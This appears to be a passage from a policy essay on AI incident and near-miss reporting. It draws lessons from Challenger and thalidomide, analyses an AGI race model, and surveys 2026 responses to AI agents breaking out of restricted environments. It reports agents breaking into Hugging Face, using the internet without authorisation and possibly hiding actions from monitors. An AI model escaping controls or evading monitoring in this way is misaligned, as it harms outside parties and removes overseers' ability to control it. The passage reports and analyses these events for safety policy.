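Small harms from agents built on open models are even harder to count. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what it does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) mentions a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in June 2026, in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its tactics as it spread. If criminals released such a worm, each victim might see one ordinary infection, and no AI company would have a log connecting the infections.

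Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the whole chain of companies that adapt, host and use a model. This could work for a hospital or a cloud provider, but it wouldn't work for people who want to hide what they are doing. Li and colleagues found that the known tools for making fake nude images ran on open models.

### Which small harms can be tracked now

| Small harm | Can anyone track it now? | What is missing |
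|---|---|---|
| Overcharges by one company's software | Yes, from the company's bills | A reason for the company to look |
| Sexualised images on public websites | Yes, by sampling | Images that people make or share privately |
| Minor robotaxi crashes | Partly, from crash reports and distances driven | The minor bumps that American companies no longer report |
| Signs of distress in chatbot conversations | Only by each company | Shared definitions, regular publication and outside checks |
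| Loss of independent judgement | Only by companies, in occasional studies | The same, and evidence of what happens to users later |
| Deepfake scams | Not reliably | The number of attempts |
| Harm from agents built on open models | Hardly | Anyone who can see most of the cases |
| Falling trust in institutions | Surveys can measure trust | A way to separate AI's effect from everything else |

An authority could probably improve matters fastest on chatbot distress, because a few companies hold most of the conversations and have already shown that they can measure it. These companies would need to publish the same measure every quarter, with the number of conversations it is based on, and let outsiders check a sample of the labels. A company that changed its definition would have to report figures under both the old and new definitions for a while, so that readers could tell whether a drop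 came from a safer model or a narrower definition.

None of these counts would test the accumulative hypothesis, because they measure harm and not society's ability to recover from it.

For harms that are very common or very private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys instead of incident reports. If researchers asked 10,000 randomly chosen adults whether anyone had made a fake sexual image of them in the past year, and 1% said yes, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points, so a rise to 1.5% the next year would be easy to see. The survey would miss victims who never found out, and it couldn't identify the model that made the images.

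## Whether warnings are acted on

A survey that finds a rise in fake sexual images protects people only if a company or an official acts on it. The same is true of a near-miss report, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse showed.

People may fail to respond to a warning because it makes them feel safer. They may also fully understand it but carry on because they expect that a rival will.

### Near misses that reassure people

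In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people judge a near miss. Their participants, who included students and NASA staff, read about a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft who was short of time and did not investigate a possible design flaw. In one version the mission succeeded. In another the flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in the right place and the spacecraft could still send its data. In a third the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

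*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, describes another experiment, in which participants controlled a rover on Mars and decided each morning whether to drive. They learned there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm and a 40% chance that driving through one would wreck the wheels, so driving carried a 38% risk of disaster. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75% of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

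Driving wasn't obviously irrational, because three survivals are some evidence that the engineers had overestimated the danger. If the risk were 40%, a rover would survive three storms only 22% of the time (0.6³). But the participants who knew about the earlier storms hadn't lowered their estimate. They still put the risk at 40%, as the other group did, and were more comfortable with it.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water drilling.

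These were imaginary decisions, but airlines seem to behave similarly. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines' safety improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses.

The wording of a report could therefore matter a good deal. "An engineer cancelled the order and no water left the plant" and "the order would have poisoned the city if the engineer had been at lunch" could both describe the cancelled overdose accurately. An official who read only the first might conclude that the safeguards were working.

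### How O-ring damage came to seem acceptable

NASA's engineers had known for more than four years about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced what they did with that knowledge.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. The designers expected the gas not to damage the rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them.

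After a rubber sealing ring in a space shuttle booster was damaged in flight, engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, investigated. They judged the risk acceptable because rings that lost more rubber in tests had still sealed, and because there was a second ring behind the damaged one. The shuttle flew again. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, although the original design allowed for none. In 1985 gas burned through one ring and damaged the one behind it. NASA put a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight that followed.

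Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. People accept a small departure from what they expected, it becomes the new standard, and the next departure looks small by comparison. She argues that NASA's managers followed the rules and documented each decision, while others think they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Her account is more worrying, because it implies that stricter obedience to procedure wouldn't have saved the shuttle.

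On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning because the cold might stiffen the O-rings in its booster rockets. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The evidence was better than it looked that evening, when the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about one in 300. (The true evidence is a little weaker, since the investigators chose the dividing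 line after seeing the data.)

OpenAI's staff also let hacking tests continue after early alarms in the summer of 2026, but a few weeks is too short to establish that anyone had come to see break-outs as normal. California alleges about 80 incidents, and the internal records of these could show such a shift if staff accepted behavior in June that they would have stopped in March.

### A near miss that changed the law

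American officials handled the drug thalidomide much better. The company William S. Merrell wanted to sell it as a sedative in the United States, as other companies already did in Europe. At the time, an application to sell a drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and each request restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to doctors.

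The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments 87 days later. Since then, companies have had to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it, and to report adverse reactions to the FDA.

Legislators could move quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill, though other senators had weakened it. Photographs of injured children made it easy to see the American episode as a near-disaster. The law also applied to every company that sold drugs in the country, so careful companies didn't lose business to careless ones. An existing agency enforced the law and kept doing so after the newspapers lost interest.

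This precedent is less encouraging than it first appears, because the United States had a near miss only by comparison with countries where the disaster happened.

### Why a warning might not slow a race

No legislature can bind every AI developer in the world, so a government that takes a warning seriously may fear that a less careful government will get ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this as a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do.

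The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it is safe.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the country that comes second.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is what a disaster would cost each country.
- I is the cost of deploying it.

The country that deploys first (L, for leader) and the one that comes second (F, for follower) can expect

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

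F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both formulas contain the term (1 − π)D, because an AGI disaster would hurt both countries equally, whichever one caused it. A country has no preference between going first and second when L = F. The disaster term then cancels, which leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If AGI is worth more than this, each country would rather go first. The formula doesn't include the harm from a disaster, so the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make either country more cautious.

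An invented example shows the effect. Let V be 20 and I be 10, and suppose the second country gets nothing.

| | Before a warning | The warning doubles the expected cost of disaster | The warning halves confidence in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AGI is safe (π) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cost of a disaster to each country (D) | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Expected result of going first | −14 | −34 | −62 |
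| Expected result of going second | −20 | −40 | −60 |
| Better choice | First | First | Second |

Before the warning, a country that goes first expects to lose 14, which is still better than losing 20. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 37.5, where the expected loss from going first reaches zero. If the loss from a disaster were twice as large, the region would extend to 62.5.

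Tan concludes that a warning shot by itself is unlikely to slow the race. This follows if the warning changes only D. But the formula also includes π, and the last column shows that a country may hold back if it loses enough confidence that its AGI is safe. A break-out would be quite likely to cause such a loss of confidence, since it would reveal that safeguards are worse than people thought.

The result also depends on what happens to a country that waits. In Tan's formula for going second, the rival has already deployed its AGI, with the same chance of disaster. If both countries waited, each would get zero, which is better than −14. Tan excludes this case by assuming that the race is under way and the rival will keep accelerating. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND modelled the choice before a race begins, and Tan reports that they found mutual restraint could be stable if the harm from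 misaligned AGI exceeded the advantage of being first.

The argument also requires the winner to take nearly everything. If the second country got 40% of the value, AGI would have to be worth 62.5 before either country wanted to go first. The disaster term wouldn't cancel completely if the country that caused a disaster faced a larger penalty than the other. In the example, an extra penalty of 30 would raise the threshold for going first from 12.5 to 20. Tan therefore thinks a warning could work if it led governments to impose liability or share the gains, and suggests making developers post a bond that they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate.

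A warning could speed up the race if each side believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a warning doubles how bad it thinks a disaster would be, the advantage of going first rises from 16 to 26, because the country has more to lose by letting its rival build AGI first.

Some officials reason roughly as Tan assumes. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, argued in October that slowing down wouldn't stop adversaries from advancing. But the model describes a final decision to deploy AGI, and nobody has tested it against such a decision. It is less informative about an incident like the one at Hugging Face, after which the developer faced lawsuits, repairs and worried customers, problems its rivals largely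 avoided.

### Pauses and promises at the companies

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down for a while. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for two weeks in August it paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

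After another escape on 20 September, in which a research model exploited a configuration error, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

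Stopping training was a serious response, and OpenAI probably learned more from the agents' practice break-outs than it would have from a written review. It is harder to tell whether the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

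The same tests led OpenAI's agents to a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous. But they hadn't released a new version, so the fix didn't reach other companies, which kept using the faulty one.

OpenAI also published its own framework for reporting misalignment in September and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

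OpenAI then asked California legislators to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a post in which the company proposed making developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" would cover near misses. But the quoted passage is about monitoring, and developers required to look for break-outs wouldn't necessarily have to report them to the state.

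Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the state legislators who wrote their states' AI safety laws, called the break-in at Hugging Face a warning shot. On 4 September they proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which AI companies would negotiate together and outside parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and said the framework shouldn't replace legislation.

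An agreement like this addresses the weakest assumption in Tan's model, that a country or company can't count on its rival to wait. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the rewards for winning unchanged. Outside verification would help companies trust that their rivals had slowed down, but they would still be tempted to leave the agreement when they were close to winning.

### The federal response

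Six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

The AI accord sets deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company misses them, although the accord has no penalty for doing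 so.

The administration's position on incident reports has been less consistent. In early October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that no compliance checks or penalties had been specified. About a week later Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to send the president its recommendations.

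In November officials turned from threats to incentives, urging federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's. National reporting standards were still in progress, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. An older law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

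The most useful federal document so far may be guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published in October. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and gives developers a way to share both kinds of event with the agencies.

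The break-in at Hugging Face and the agents' unauthorised use of the internet in May would both count under these definitions. The federal government therefore recommends much of what supporters of near-miss reporting want, but does not require it.

An agency must also be free to act on the warnings it receives. Staff at the Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That might get an urgent warning to the president faster, but it might also make it harder for the centre to publish a finding that embarrassed an administration intent on winning the AI race.

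### California's recommendations

California has the most detailed plan. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare it, and his office released it on 18 November. The state would set safety standards, require independent checks throughout a model's training and use, and gain the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

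Under the recommendations, the state would expand the reporting of safety incidents and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about near misses that a company hasn't disclosed.

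The reporting deadline matters less than the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's early alarms fell below the present threshold, so a 48-hour limit would have changed nothing unless legislators had also widened the definition.

Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could also order a developer to halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would apply while a court reviewed it. This power is closer to the one Kelsey had at the FDA than anything in SB 53, which gives officials who receive an alarming report no power to stop the model.

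None of this is law yet. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

Representative Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, she will have to introduce it again.

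| Response | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent verifiers and AI auditors | Binding | Signed; agencies have orders to put them into effect quickly |
| Training pauses | Voluntary | Temporary; OpenAI resumed on 1 October |
| White House accord | Voluntary | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |
| Federal guidance on control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Published in October |
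| Federal duty to report incidents | Announced, without a known penalty | Officials are still designing the process |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework | Proposed | The companies would have to negotiate it |
| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | Proposed | Need legislation |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed | Need legislation |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Trahan was still rewriting it in November |

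California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also end in a binding order, but it relies on laws that existed before the break-in.

### Warnings that killed nobody

The break-in at Hugging Face injured no one, but it led two of the largest developers to interrupt their training and revealed many other incidents. Legislators have been slower than developers to respond. Twenty weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in, neither California nor Congress had changed what developers must report, whereas Congress changed the drug laws within 13 weeks of the story about Kelsey.

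That comparison is a little unfair, because Kefauver's bill was already before the Senate, while California's recommendations came out when its legislators were away. Voters also seem to have noticed, as Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from November's elections in which more than half said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. If California and Congress pass strict reporting laws in 2027, the break-in will look like a warning that was acted on slowly. If they don't, most of the remaining measures will depend on companies' willingness to continue them.

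A single episode with no deaths can't show how governments would respond to an AI incident that killed hundreds of people. Victims' families could demand a law, as they did after thalidomide. There might also be a rush to blame a terrorist or a foreign rival, which is the wrong lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. It's unclear which reaction would be stronger.

Even deaths don't guarantee lasting change. After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the booster joints, and the O-rings never caused another accident. But foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle during launch, and because the shuttle kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam punched a hole in Columbia's wing, and seven more astronauts died during reentry.
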